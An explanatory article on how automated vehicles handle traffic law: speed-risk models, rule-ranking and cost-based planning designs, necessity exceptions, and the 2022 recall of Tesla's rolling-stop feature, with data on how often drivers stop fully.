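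Both models use the mean speed of traffic, which hardly changes when a single car speeds up from 65 to 75 mph to join the others. The models alone therefore cannot show whether that car's passengers are safer. However, Elvik and colleagues compared the models with studies of individual drivers and concluded that the relationship was the same. This fits the Australian case-control results and is evidence against the idea that one car can speed up without adding risk.

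Part of the reason is simple physics. A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers while the driver or software reacts, plus the braking distance:

d = vt + v²/2a

With a reaction time of 1 second and braking of 7 m/s², a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h, 32 metres from 55 and 52 metres from 75. If an obstacle is 28 metres ahead, a car doing 50 stops just in time, a car doing 55 hits it at about 28 km/h, and a car doing 75 hits it at about 66 km/h. Software that reacts faster than a person shortens the distance travelled before braking, but the braking distance still grows with the square of the speed.

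### What many compliant cars would do

A human driver who keeps to the limit is one car among thousands. A manufacturer's choice applies to its whole fleet, so it can change the mean speed itself. Suppose that everyone on a motorway with a 65 mph limit drives at 75, and that a growing share of the cars switches to 65 while the rest overtake freely. The power model and Hauer's reasoning then give these figures for ten miles of road with 1,000 cars an hour:

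| Share of cars at 65 mph | Mean speed | Injury accidents | Fatal accidents | Overtakings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 mph | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 74 mph | 97 | 95 | about 1,850 |
| 50% | 70 mph | 87 | 76 | about 5,130 |
| 90% | 66 mph | 77 | 60 | about 1,850 |
| All | 65 mph | 75 | 56 | 0 |

The accident columns are calculated with Nilsson's exponents from a starting level of 100, not observed. They leave out any harm from the extra overtaking, which is greatest when half the cars comply. Annoyed drivers may also tailgate or overtake badly, as the hateful gestures at Delphi's car suggest. The benefits of a lower mean speed could therefore be smaller than the table implies during a long period of mixed traffic. Once most cars comply, both the mean and the spread of speeds fall.

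On a road with one lane each way, compliant cars would slow others down sooner. Suppose 300 cars an hour enter a five-mile stretch at random times, with a 50 mph limit and no chance to overtake. If a tenth of them drive at 50 and the rest want to do 55, about a quarter of the faster cars will have caught up with a compliant one by the end.

In an American trial, changing the posted limit by as much as 20 mph generally moved actual speeds by less than 2 mph, according to Shinar. Enforcement works better. A 1997 analysis by Elvik, cited by Shinar, found that speed cameras in several countries cut injury crashes by 17%. Fitzharris and colleagues estimated that ending all speeding in Victoria would prevent 7.9% of crashes that put a driver in hospital, although most drivers there already comply. The gain could be larger where most drivers speed.

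Cars that match the speed of surrounding traffic do not slow it down, because the average speed then depends entirely on the other drivers. If half the cars on a road match the traffic and the other half drive 10 mph over the limit, the average stays 10 mph over. If the other drivers start going 15 mph over, the matching cars will follow. They would also follow drivers who kept to the limit, so a fleet of matching cars reinforces whatever habits the other drivers have. A company can truthfully say that its car was only keeping up with traffic, even though its fleet helps keep that traffic above the limit.

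### Motorways and streets with pedestrians

The case for matching the traffic is strongest on motorways, where speeds are high, nobody is on foot, and most encounters are with vehicles going the same way. A car that joins far below the speed of the traffic forces others to brake, and a 1968 study of US Interstate highways by Cirillo found more crashes near interchanges. But once a car has joined, it can keep to the limit in the slow lane, where trucks often drive more slowly anyway. On the rural highways Solomon studied, trucks were several mph slower than cars, yet they had accidents about as often by day, and at night cars had nearly three times the accident rate of large trucks. This may partly be because truck drivers are professionals, but a modest difference in speed did not make their vehicles unusually accident-prone.

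On a city street, the people most at risk from a car's speed are often pedestrians, who are not part of the traffic. A pedestrian hit at 30 to 40 mph is 3.5 to 5.5 times as likely to die as one hit at under 30 mph, according to the *Inappropriate speed factsheet* from Britain's Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents. Lower speeds are still dangerous, since about half of pedestrian deaths happen at 30 mph or less.

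Direct evidence on how speed affects the chance of hitting a pedestrian is scarcer. Pasanen and Salmivaara filmed an intersection in Helsinki for more than a year and recorded 11 collisions with pedestrians. In eight of them, the car had a clear road ahead. These eight cars averaged 30 mph, while the traffic averaged 24 mph and the limit was 25 mph. In the Adelaide study, however, the cars that hit pedestrians were not going much faster than the comparison cars.

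A car's speed is just as dangerous to a pedestrian who steps out when the car is keeping up with traffic. Cars in Polish towns average almost 59 km/h where the limit is 50. With the same reaction time and brakes as before, a car matching that speed would still be doing about 38 km/h at the point where a car keeping to the limit would have stopped.

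## Designs that rank traffic rules and allow exceptions, 2016 to 2022

Developers of early test cars settled conflicts between law and common practice one at a time, as Google did with four-way stops and speeding traffic. From about 2016, engineers and lawyers looked for general methods to decide when a car may break a traffic rule and to write those decisions into software.

### Why traffic law resists coding

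Traffic law is harder to turn into software than one might expect of a body of law that is short, changes slowly and consists mostly of concrete instructions. *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (Prakken, 2017), a study of Dutch law by a specialist in AI and legal reasoning, explains why.

Some terms in Dutch traffic law are vague. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", and must stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to do so reasonably. Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act forbids anyone to cause danger or impede traffic, but does not define either. Prakken thought that Google's car, which had a queue of traffic behind it on El Camino Real, would have broken this article. Other terms are clear to people but difficult to apply using sensors. For instance, road users may not cut through a motorised funeral procession, so the car has to recognise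 one.

Dutch law settles most conflicts between traffic rules by ranking them. A police officer's instructions override signs, temporary signs override permanent ones, and a specific rule overrides a general one. The statutes don't settle every conflict, and in 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that the duty to give way during special manoeuvres, such as reversing or changing lanes, overrides all other priority rules. Article 5 is also an unwritten exception to every detailed rule, because a driver must not follow a rule when doing so would cause danger.

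Logic can represent the written rules and their exceptions. Prakken proposed turning the ranking into explicit exceptions, so that the duty to keep right becomes "keep to the rightmost lane unless an exception applies". The software then lists the exceptions, such as a motorway traffic jam or an officer's signal. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a system of this type. Bhuiyan coded the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, and had experts assess the system's answers in simulated scenarios. However, logic cannot recognise an exception that nobody has written down, or determine how slow a car must be to impede traffic. A computer could not reliably learn this from Dutch court decisions either, because they were too few and too varied. Prakken suggested that industry and government agree on standards that define the vague terms precisely enough for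 a car to follow.

Prakken compared three ways to design a law-abiding car. Under "regimentation", engineers make it impossible in advance for the car to break the law, which works only if they can foresee the situations it will meet. In a reasoning design, the car stores a formal version of the law and applies it while driving. In a training design, the software learns lawful driving from examples, as in later work on imitation learning, but nobody can guarantee that the car will drive lawfully. Prakken argued that engineers need a formal version of the law for all three designs, if only to check the car against it.

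Even a perfect formal version of traffic law would not settle what the car should do. Prakken pointed out that some illegal driving is socially acceptable, such as going slightly over the speed limit in a line of cars all doing the same. The law should therefore guide the car but not always determine what it does. Prakken offered no method for deciding when the car should depart from the law.

### The double yellow line

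*Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016), by two Stanford engineers, proposed such a method. It uses optimal control, in which a computer compares the steering and braking commands available to the car and picks those with the lowest total cost. A simple cost function for steering is:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the car's distance from its intended path at moment i, and δ is the steering angle. The weights C₁ and C₂ set the balance between following the path closely and steering smoothly. If C₂ is large, the car steers gently but drifts further from its path.

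Engineers can also impose a hard constraint, a limit that the car may not cross whatever the benefit. Gerdes and Thornton's main example was a two-lane road where an obstacle, such as a double-parked car, blocks the automated car's lane. If the double yellow line is a hard constraint, the automated car stops behind the obstacle and stays there, leaving its passengers stuck and the drivers behind with a longer obstacle to get past.

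The alternative is to make the line a soft constraint, so that the car can cross it but incurs a penalty. Not hitting other vehicles remains a hard constraint, so the car passes only when the opposite lane is clear. Engineers can set a low penalty where the road allows overtaking and a high one where the car cannot see far enough ahead.

Gerdes and Thornton argued that people already treat traffic law as a cost, weighing the time they save by breaking it against the chance of a ticket. They concluded that a car sharing the road with people could treat the ban on collisions as a constraint and the traffic code as a set of costs. They admitted that a robot programmed to break the law systematically is "somewhat unsettling", but thought cars that followed the law rigidly might slow traffic and lose public acceptance.

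*Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018), a doctoral thesis, tested the double-yellow-line case with a real vehicle. Thornton described the possible results in New Atlas' *Should autonomous vehicles be programmed to break the law?* The car can stop. It can cross the line as little as possible and pass very close to the obstacle, which is "very uncomfortable" for the passenger on that side. It can also move well into the opposite lane to leave plenty of room.

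The drawback of weights is that they let a car break the law whenever obeying it would add more penalty points. Suppose that each second of delay adds 1 point and crossing the line adds 60. The car will cross if it expects to wait more than a minute. If an engineer changes the 60 to 5, it will cross to avoid any wait longer than five seconds. A small change in the code can therefore make a rare exception routine, and nobody outside the company would see the change.

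### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) ranked rules by priority instead of assigning penalties for breaking them. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the car parts supplier Aptiv.

In a rulebook, a rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero meaning full compliance and higher scores meaning worse violations. An outcome includes the movements of everybody involved, not only the car's. For a 45 km/h speed limit, Censi and colleagues multiplied the time spent above the limit by the size of the excess. If every violation scored 1 instead, a car that had to exceed the limit would have no reason to exceed it only slightly. Because no outcome is forbidden, the car always has a least bad option.

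The rulebook then ranks the rules. The ranking can be partial, which means that some pairs of rules have no order between them. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y, written x ≲ y, under this condition:

x ≲ y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

An outcome that does worse than another on one rule can still be preferred, but only if it does better on a more important rule. If the ranking is complete, this works like alphabetical order. The car compares two outcomes on the top rule and looks at the next rule only if they tie.

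Suppose a truck partly blocks a car's lane beside a solid centre line, and the car is too close to stop. The car has three possible trajectories, and three rules score each one. The collision rule scores the speed of impact. The clearance rule scores how far the car falls short of a 1-metre gap to the truck, and the line rule scores how far the car goes over the line.

| Trajectory | Collision (m/s) | Clearance (m short) | Line (m over) |
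|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane and hit the truck | 4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane, 0.3 m from the truck | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Cross the line and pass 1 m from the truck | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

If the collision rule ranks highest and the other two rules are not ranked against each other, braking is the worst choice. It does better than crossing on the line rule, but the collision rule matters more, and braking does worse on it. Neither squeezing past nor crossing the line ranks above the other, because each does better on one of the two unranked rules. The rulebook permits either, and the engineers can leave the choice open or refine the ranking. The car crosses the line if the clearance rule ranks higher and squeezes past if the line rule does. Censi and colleagues obtained both results from the planning software of a Renault Zoe test car when it had to pass a stationary vehicle.

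Engineers can also give the two rules equal rank and merge them into a weighted sum. If a metre of missing clearance counts twice as much as a metre over the line, squeezing past gets a penalty of 1.4 and crossing the line gets 0.7, so the car crosses. Rulebooks can therefore include weighted trade-offs, but only between rules that engineers have deliberately ranked equally.

Waiting behind the truck breaks none of the three rules, so a car with room to stop would wait until the truck left. To make it pass, the rulebook needs another rule, against being blocked, that ranks above the line rule. Censi and colleagues included such a rule in their version of the example and ranked it above both clearance and the line. The designer therefore still has to weigh law against convenience when deciding where to rank progress.

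Strict ranking also has a drawback, because the car will accept a violation of any size on a lower rule for a tiny gain on a higher one. If the clearance rule ranks above the rule against crossing the line and the required gap is 1.5 metres instead of 1, the car in the example goes 1.2 metres into the opposite lane. The threshold can matter as much as the ranking. Censi and colleagues suggested learning such thresholds from data, so that a car adapts to local driving culture while the top-ranked safety rules stay fixed.

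A further experiment tested the effect of ranking collisions by fault. It fed the software false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, too close to stop for. One was driving the wrong way in the car's own lane, and the other was in the opposite lane. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. When collisions that would be the car's own fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

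nuTonomy's own code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen ranked groups. Engineers can add a local rule at the bottom without reversing any preference that the rulebook already contains. Censi and colleagues wanted public debate and national regulation, not engineers, to determine the priorities that concern safety and liability.

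### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

To rank collisions by fault, a car needs a definition of fault. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents the best-known formal definition, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which was developed at Mobileye, a company that makes driver assistance technology. RSS is a mathematical version of the "duty of care" in negligence law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others.

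Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to guarantee that a car never causes a crash and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It can't guarantee that others will never hit the car, for example when traffic boxes it in on all sides. If every driver followed the model, there would be no crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought that test driving could never provide such assurance. By their estimate, demonstrating a fatality rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

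The central formula gives the safe distance behind another vehicle. In the form that *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) reproduces, with simpler symbols, it is:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

The rear car travels at vᵣ and the front car at v_f. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at B, while the rear car accelerates at its maximum rate a during its reaction time ρ and then brakes at no less than b. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

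Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (about 67 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 56.25, or about 55 metres. If engineers assume that the rear car also brakes at 8 m/s², the distance drops to about 19 metres. In dense traffic, other drivers would keep moving into a 55-metre gap, but a 19-metre gap leaves little margin on a wet road. What counts as reasonable therefore depends on the parameters, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted companies to settle with regulators. They also wanted the model to allow agile driving, because overly defensive cars confuse other drivers and block traffic.

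When the gap falls below the safe distance, the car must make a "proper response", in this case braking. If a crash follows, the party that failed to respond properly is responsible. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs that the model is safe for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in the same lane. Such proofs hold only while the assumptions do, so they do not cover a driver who brakes harder than B.

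### Exceptions that the law already excuses

RSS defines careful driving but not when a careful driver may break the traffic code. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) takes its answer from existing American law. Gerdes co-wrote the paper and worked with engineers at Ford. According to Stanford HAI's interview with him, *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), the project began with the question of whether Ford's policy of always following the law applied to automated driving.

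Other parts of the law excuse some breaches of the traffic code. In a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California appeals court held that citizens need not "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". A Texas court held that a driver may prudently leave the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed into it. The general principle is the necessity defence, which in Florida requires a real and imminent danger of significant harm that the defendant did not intentionally cause and had no other reasonable way to avoid. The harm avoided must also outweigh the harm done.

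D'Amato and colleagues turned this into four principles for automated driving systems:

- **Principle 0:** The system owes a strict duty of care to each road user, and may not breach its duty to one in order to resolve a conflict with another.
- **Principle 1:** It may set aside a traffic rule when this is necessary to avoid an imminent collision, no lawful action would avoid it, obeying would do more harm, and no other road user's safety margin suffers.
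- **Principle 2A:** Otherwise it must comply with every explicit traffic rule.
- **Principle 2B:** Where a rule calls for judgement, it may choose the manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is not unreasonable.

The planning software applies the principles using two distances around the car. The duty of care envelope is the smallest acceptable gap to another road user, and the collision envelope is roughly the surface of the car plus an allowance for sensor error. Only a predicted breach of the collision envelope counts as an imminent collision. The software must also predict that the car can return to lawful driving or reach a safe state by the end of the plan, which usually covers about ten seconds.

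If a pedestrian steps out and the car cannot stop in time, it crosses the double yellow line when the opposite lane is empty, then returns. If another car is coming, it stays in its lane and brakes as hard as possible, even if it will still hit the pedestrian. The system does not weigh one person's injuries against another's. Read strictly, the principles also forbid a swerve that would pass too close to the oncoming car without touching it. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledged that an overly large envelope takes away options for avoiding a crash, and noted that the RSS following distance is considerably longer than the law requires.

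Whether the car may pass a double-parked truck depends on the wording of the local law. If the law has an exception for obstructions, the car may treat the truck as one, since "obstruction" calls for judgement, and pass when it is safe. If the law has no exception, the car must wait, and the developer can ask regulators to change the rule.

This approach is stricter than the one Gerdes and Thornton took in 2016, which treated traffic law as a cost. By 2023 Gerdes was saying that there is "no legal basis" for an automated car to speed just because people do. D'Amato and colleagues admitted that strict compliance may reduce mobility somewhat. In return, lawmakers keep control, because changing the traffic code changes how the cars drive, which is often not true of human drivers.

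### Goal functions set by public bodies

*Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) expresses less confidence that existing law is enough. Traffic rules rely on drivers' discretion, and engineers cannot list every situation that requires it. Reed and colleagues also doubted that software could learn discretion from examples, because the examples do not include the reasons for people's choices.

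One proposal was for governments to adopt "ethical goal functions", formulas that score a car's possible actions with safety as the main aim. The car would choose the action with the highest score. Public bodies would write the function after consulting citizens, test it in simulation and revise it as crash data accumulated. Each country could have its own, and a car would switch functions at the border. Manufacturers could still make their cars drive more comfortably or more sportily within the limits set by the function.

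To show why such a function was needed, Reed and colleagues examined the 178 responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales. No respondent wanted cars to go far over the speed limit. Some thought an automated car should never exceed it, and some warned that any tolerance would become the new limit. Others would allow cars to exceed it briefly, for instance to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrived, and suggested a maximum of 5 or 10 seconds.

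The consultation also asked when a car might mount the kerb. Most respondents would allow this as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would allow it to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third would allow it to keep traffic flowing. The respondents were people and organisations that chose to take part, so these shares do not measure public opinion.

Reed and colleagues did not write a goal function, and in 2021 no legislature had provided one. D'Amato and colleagues thought that no new law was necessary. The two groups disagree mostly about how much discretion remains after applying the necessity defence and the vague terms in existing codes. Their proposals would probably give similar results for swerving around a pedestrian. They could differ over keeping up with traffic that exceeds the speed limit, because a public body could choose a goal function that allows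 this, while D'Amato and colleagues would require a change in the limit.

### A rolling stop on an empty road

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign, its sensors have a clear view and nobody is near. Rolling through would save about three seconds. The designs lead to different results:

| Design | What the car does | What determines this |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign as a hard constraint | Stops fully | The constraint allows no exceptions |
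| Traffic law as a cost (Gerdes and Thornton) | Rolls if three seconds cost more than the breach | The weights |
| Rulebook (Censi and colleagues) | Stops fully if the stop rule ranks above progress | The ranking, in which progress is usually near the bottom |
| RSS (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues) | Either | No safe distance is at stake, so other software decides |
| Exceptional driving principles (D'Amato and colleagues) | Stops fully | The rule is explicit and no collision is imminent |
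| Ethical goal function (Reed and colleagues) | Depends on the country | The function that its public body adopts |

A strictly ranked rulebook cannot easily reproduce the rolling stops people make. If progress ranked above the stop rule, the car would break the stop rule by any amount to save any amount of time, and only the safety rules would slow it down. To make it roll at walking pace, engineers would have to combine the two rules into a weighted sum, so they would still have to decide how much compliance to trade for time.

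An exception for necessity is easier to encode than one for convenience. Planning software already predicts collisions, so it can test whether one is imminent and whether a lawful manoeuvre would avoid it. The exception begins with a specific danger and ends when the danger has passed. Convenience has no such trigger, because ignoring any stop sign saves a few seconds, and the traffic code does not specify how many seconds justify a breach.

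The harms are also easier to compare in a case of necessity, when the car breaks a rule to prevent a crash. D'Amato and colleagues reduce that comparison to whether there is a collision. For a rolling stop, the software must weigh a small but certain time saving for its passengers against a tiny risk to someone else, such as a cyclist the sensors missed. That risk is hard to measure, and it adds up across a fleet. If 100,000 cars each rolled through ten stop signs a day, and one roll in 100 million ended in a crash, there would be a crash about every 100 days. The company would have to defend each crash in court as the result of a deliberate design choice, without a necessity defence.

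Encoding necessity is still difficult because the car can get the facts wrong. If its sensors mistake a plastic bag for a child, it may cross the centre line unnecessarily. Prediction errors can also make a lawful manoeuvre look impossible. Engineers can measure and reduce these factual errors, but they cannot use better sensors to decide how much three seconds are worth.

### Language models and local rules, 2025 and 2026

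Recent research uses language models to interpret the text of the law, which Prakken thought logic could not do. The 2025 review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* describes a system in which an agent searches a regional database of laws, driving manuals and court precedents for the rules relevant to the car's current situation. The car could follow a new law without retraining if somebody updated the database.

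*MILD* (2026) applies the same idea to a system that works with a human driver. Its database holds local traffic rules, the vehicle's technical limits and the driver's preferences. The software retrieves the relevant entries, uses them to choose a strategy, and checks the strategy against them. This leaves a record that engineers can audit. But the check will not catch a rule that the search missed, because it uses the same entries.

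A sign above a motorway may govern only one lane, or only trucks, so finding a rule does not establish that it applies. The model in *Reasoning to Regulate* (2026) therefore generates a step-by-step explanation of why a rule does or does not apply to a particular lane before it gives its answer. *DriveCombo* (2026) is a benchmark for reasoning about several traffic rules in combination. Dutch law needed rankings and rulings from its Supreme Court to handle such combinations.

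Other researchers build the rules into training. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026) starts with a model that turns camera images and text into driving commands, and trains it on demonstrations by expert drivers. The researchers wrote parts of Britain's Highway Code as logical rules, covering speed, following distance and priority. A separate vision-language model describes the scene, and the rules are used to check whether the likely result of each command would be lawful. Further training rewards the driving model for complying with the rules and penalizes it for departing from what the expert did. The resulting model predicted the experts' actions more accurately and followed the coded rules better than the version trained on demonstrations alone.

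The two parts of this reward agree as long as the experts obey the law. If an expert rolls through a stop sign that the coded rules cover, one part favours rolling and the other favours stopping, and their relative weight determines what the car learns. The penalty for breaking the law is then part of the training, whereas for the double yellow line it was a visible number in the planning software.

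## Tesla's rolling-stop feature and its recall, 2020 to 2022

On October 20, 2020, Tesla sent software update 2020.40.4.10 to a small group of customers testing Full Self-Driving, then called "FSD Beta". The update let their cars roll through some stop signs. This was a traffic-rule exception for convenience, the hardest kind to justify. FSD was driver assistance, so the customer was still legally the driver.

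Fifteen months later, Tesla filed the defect report required for a recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), in which it explained how the feature worked.

### The seven conditions

The car rolled through a stop sign only if all of these conditions held:

1. The driver had enabled the feature in the FSD Beta profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where every road into the intersection has a stop sign.
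3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. The software detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near it.
6. The car had sufficient visibility as it approached.
7. Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop. Otherwise it went through at 0.1 to 5.6 mph. The upper limit is 2.5 metres per second, so it was probably a round number in the code.

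The first condition is about the driver's consent and the other six limit the danger, but none requires a reason for not stopping. The necessity principles that D'Amato and colleagues drew from American law would therefore have ruled out the feature, however safe it was. Tesla also did not define a "relevant" car or pedestrian in the filing, or give a figure for sufficient visibility.

### When the feature appeared

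Several accounts date the feature to October 2021. In a letter published by Blumenthal's office (2022), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey wrote that an update "last October" had introduced it. A Bloomberg story in Fortune (2022) dated the software to "last fall". The Reuters report in Insurance Journal gave the release date as "Oct. 20" without a year, which readers in February 2022 would naturally take to mean 2021.

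Tesla's filing dates the rolling-stop feature to 2020, and the version number also begins with 2020. The cars could already roll through stop signs when the October 2021 update, FSD Beta 10.3, added profiles that, according to its release notes, let drivers control behaviours "like rolling stops". Tesla North's *Tesla 2021.36.5.2 Software Update* (2021) reproduced the notes on October 23, and Not Tesla App's *FSD v10.3 Release Notes* has the same text.

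However, the first of the seven conditions refers to those profiles, which did not exist when the feature came out, so Tesla's list must describe the feature as it stood in January 2022. The filing does not explain how the first testers turned the feature on or whether they could turn it off.

Few cars had the feature in its first year. About 2,000 were running the test software in the third quarter of 2021, and nearly 60,000 by late January 2022, according to the Associated Press report in CBS News' *Tesla Recall*.

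### From the "Assertive" profile to the recall

The three profiles were Chill, Average and Assertive. The car would perform rolling stops in two of them, according to Nedelea (2022), *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes*. Tesla withdrew the update after two days and then restored it, according to the TechCrunch story in the AI Incident Database's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ beta features an ‘Assertive’ mode with rolling stops* (2022). The description of Assertive listed smaller following distances and possible rolling stops.

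Hardly anyone outside the test group noticed the feature until January 9, 2022, when Emma Roth wrote about the Assertive profile in The Verge. Tesla met NHTSA the next day to discuss the feature and its operating conditions. The agency may already have been asking questions, since a day is very quick for a response to one article. On January 13, Streetsblog's *Why Tesla Can Program Its Cars to Break Road Safety Laws* (2022) called a recall "anytime soon" unlikely. Tesla and NHTSA met again on January 19, and Tesla decided to disable the feature on January 20.

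Tesla filed the defect report on January 27. The recall, number 22V-037, covered 53,822 Model S, 3, X and Y cars from the 2016 to 2022 model years. Tesla counted every car that had FSD Beta on version 2020.40.4.10 or later, including those whose owners had chosen Chill. It estimated that 100% of them had the defect, since the cars were working as Tesla had designed them. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* states that the recall also covered some Canadian cars.

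Tesla removed the feature through a free software update, version 2021.44.30.15, which did not require a visit to a service centre. Tesla had begun sending out the update by February 2, the day after the recall became public, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla releases new FSD Beta software update 10.10*. Most owners probably had the update well before the official notification letters, due on March 28.

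### What a full stop costs and what it buys

If a car's software takes half a second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s², the car stops from 5.6 mph in about 2.3 metres. By the stopping-distance formula given earlier, d = vt + v²/2a, it covers 1.25 metres while reacting and 1.04 metres while braking. The braking rate is realistic, since Liu reported in *Explore Driver Behavior at Rural High-Speed All-Way Stop Control Intersections* that drivers approaching six rural all-way stops near Ann Arbor, Michigan, braked at up to about 2.7 m/s². In an emergency, with braking at 7 m/s², the car would stop in about 1.7 metres.

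The time saved is also small. A car that slows steadily from speed v to zero and then returns to v averages half of v, so it takes twice as long over that stretch as a car that keeps rolling. With braking b and acceleration a, the extra time is:

Δt = (v/2) × (1/b + 1/a)

If a car brakes at 3 m/s² and accelerates at 1.5 m/s², coming to a full stop from 2.5 m/s adds 1.25 seconds compared with continuing at that speed. Pausing for a second or two to look around brings the total to about two to three seconds.

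| Rolling speed | Distance needed to halt | Time a full stop costs, without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.6 m | 0.4 s |
| 5.6 mph | 2.3 m | 1.3 s |
| 10 mph | 5.6 m | 2.2 s |

A rolling car also clears the intersection sooner. At the same rate of acceleration, it needs about 3.1 seconds to travel 15 metres from a starting speed of 5.6 mph, compared with 4.5 seconds from a standstill. This gives it less time exposed to a driver who runs the stop sign on the cross street.

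These figures assume that the software detects the person. The 2.3 metres begin at detection, and without it the car doesn't brake. Even when the software hasn't detected anyone, a full stop gives the cameras more time to pick out a cyclist beside a parked van, and gives the cyclist time to notice the car. It also helps the human supervisor, who may need a second and a half to realise that the software has missed someone. At 5.6 mph the car travels almost 4 metres in that time. But if the software still hasn't detected the cyclist after the stop, the car will drive into the intersection.

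The software could also mistake a two-way stop for an all-way stop and roll the car out in front of drivers who have no stop sign.

A collision at 5.6 mph carries about 3.5% of the energy of one at 30 mph, so most people would survive it. But even a slow car can knock down and run over a small child.

### The argument over the feature

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues". He said the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if it had a clear view and there were no cars or pedestrians. The software allowed nearly three times that speed, though the car may not often have gone that fast. Musk's description otherwise matches the conditions in the filing, and careful human drivers would defend their own rolling stops in roughly the same way.

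Before the recall, one fan blogger had offered a different defence, suggesting that "rolling stops" probably meant optional ones, such as when pulling out of a driveway or a parking lot. According to the filing, however, the feature worked only at all-way stop signs. Streetsblog answered the blogger that stops in parking lots are not optional either, and cited the National Safety Council's estimate that crashes from all causes in US parking lots and garages kill 500 people a year.

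NHTSA replied to Musk that federal law bars manufacturers from selling vehicles with defects that pose unreasonable safety risks, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe". The agency was claiming that a feature can be defective even when it works as its designers intended, whereas "defect" usually means that something has broken or that a design fails to do what its engineers intended.

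Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that towns often put four-way stops where children cross without a crossing guard, and that the software might wrongly judge that a child in the road was not "relevant" and drive on. He also told Streetsblog that a company whose test software has known defects should not be using it to push the boundaries of the law.

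A human driver who rolls through an empty intersection relies on their own eyes, and experience gives them some idea of when to trust them. Tesla's customers were relying on software that Tesla still described as a test version, which is a stronger objection to the feature than the illegality of rolling stops. Tesla required constant supervision, which weakens the objection but does not remove it, because a supervisor has little reason to look hard at an intersection after the car has behaved well at the last hundred.

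Jonathan Adkins, who directed the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, objected to the feature because he thought a carmaker should not be "taking advantage of some of our worst behaviors on the road". The association knew of no state where a rolling stop was legal.

Blumenthal and Markey wrote to Musk on February 8 that Tesla should not build features "that do not follow the rules of the road". They asked why Tesla had considered rolling stops, what alternatives it had looked at, who had given final approval, and whether any other feature broke traffic law. Tesla's Rohan Patel replied on March 4 that Autopilot and FSD helped customers "to drive safer than the average driver in the U.S." and that both required constant monitoring, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Even if Patel was right about the average, that would not show that rolling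 stops contributed to that safety, because a system can be safer overall while one of its features makes it slightly less safe.

### How many drivers stop fully

Tesla's cars were copying a very common practice. Counts of drivers at stop signs, made by different methods over more than fifty years, give similar results:

- **Berkeley, 1960s:** 14% of drivers with no cross traffic, in Feest's count.
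- **Canada, 1980s:** McKelvie and Schamer (1988) put the share at 15% when no other vehicles were about, according to azbikelaw's *Stop Sign Compliance*, an annotated list of studies.
- **Rural Michigan:** Liu found complete stops in fewer than 15% of trips. The data came from a programme that fitted recording equipment to more than 3,000 vehicles.
- **New Zealand, 2018:** 17% of drivers with no car in front of them stopped, according to Scoop's *Research shows drivers mimic bad stop sign behavior*.
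- **United States, 2022:** The rate at all-way stops may be as low as 20%, according to a study by Liu and Zhang that Jackson, Barlow and colleagues (2024), in *Bicyclist Stop-as-Yield Law Analysis*, cite.
- **Connecticut:** Reporters filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five intersections for NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads*. About 24% stopped fully, 71% rolled and 5.5% did not stop at all.

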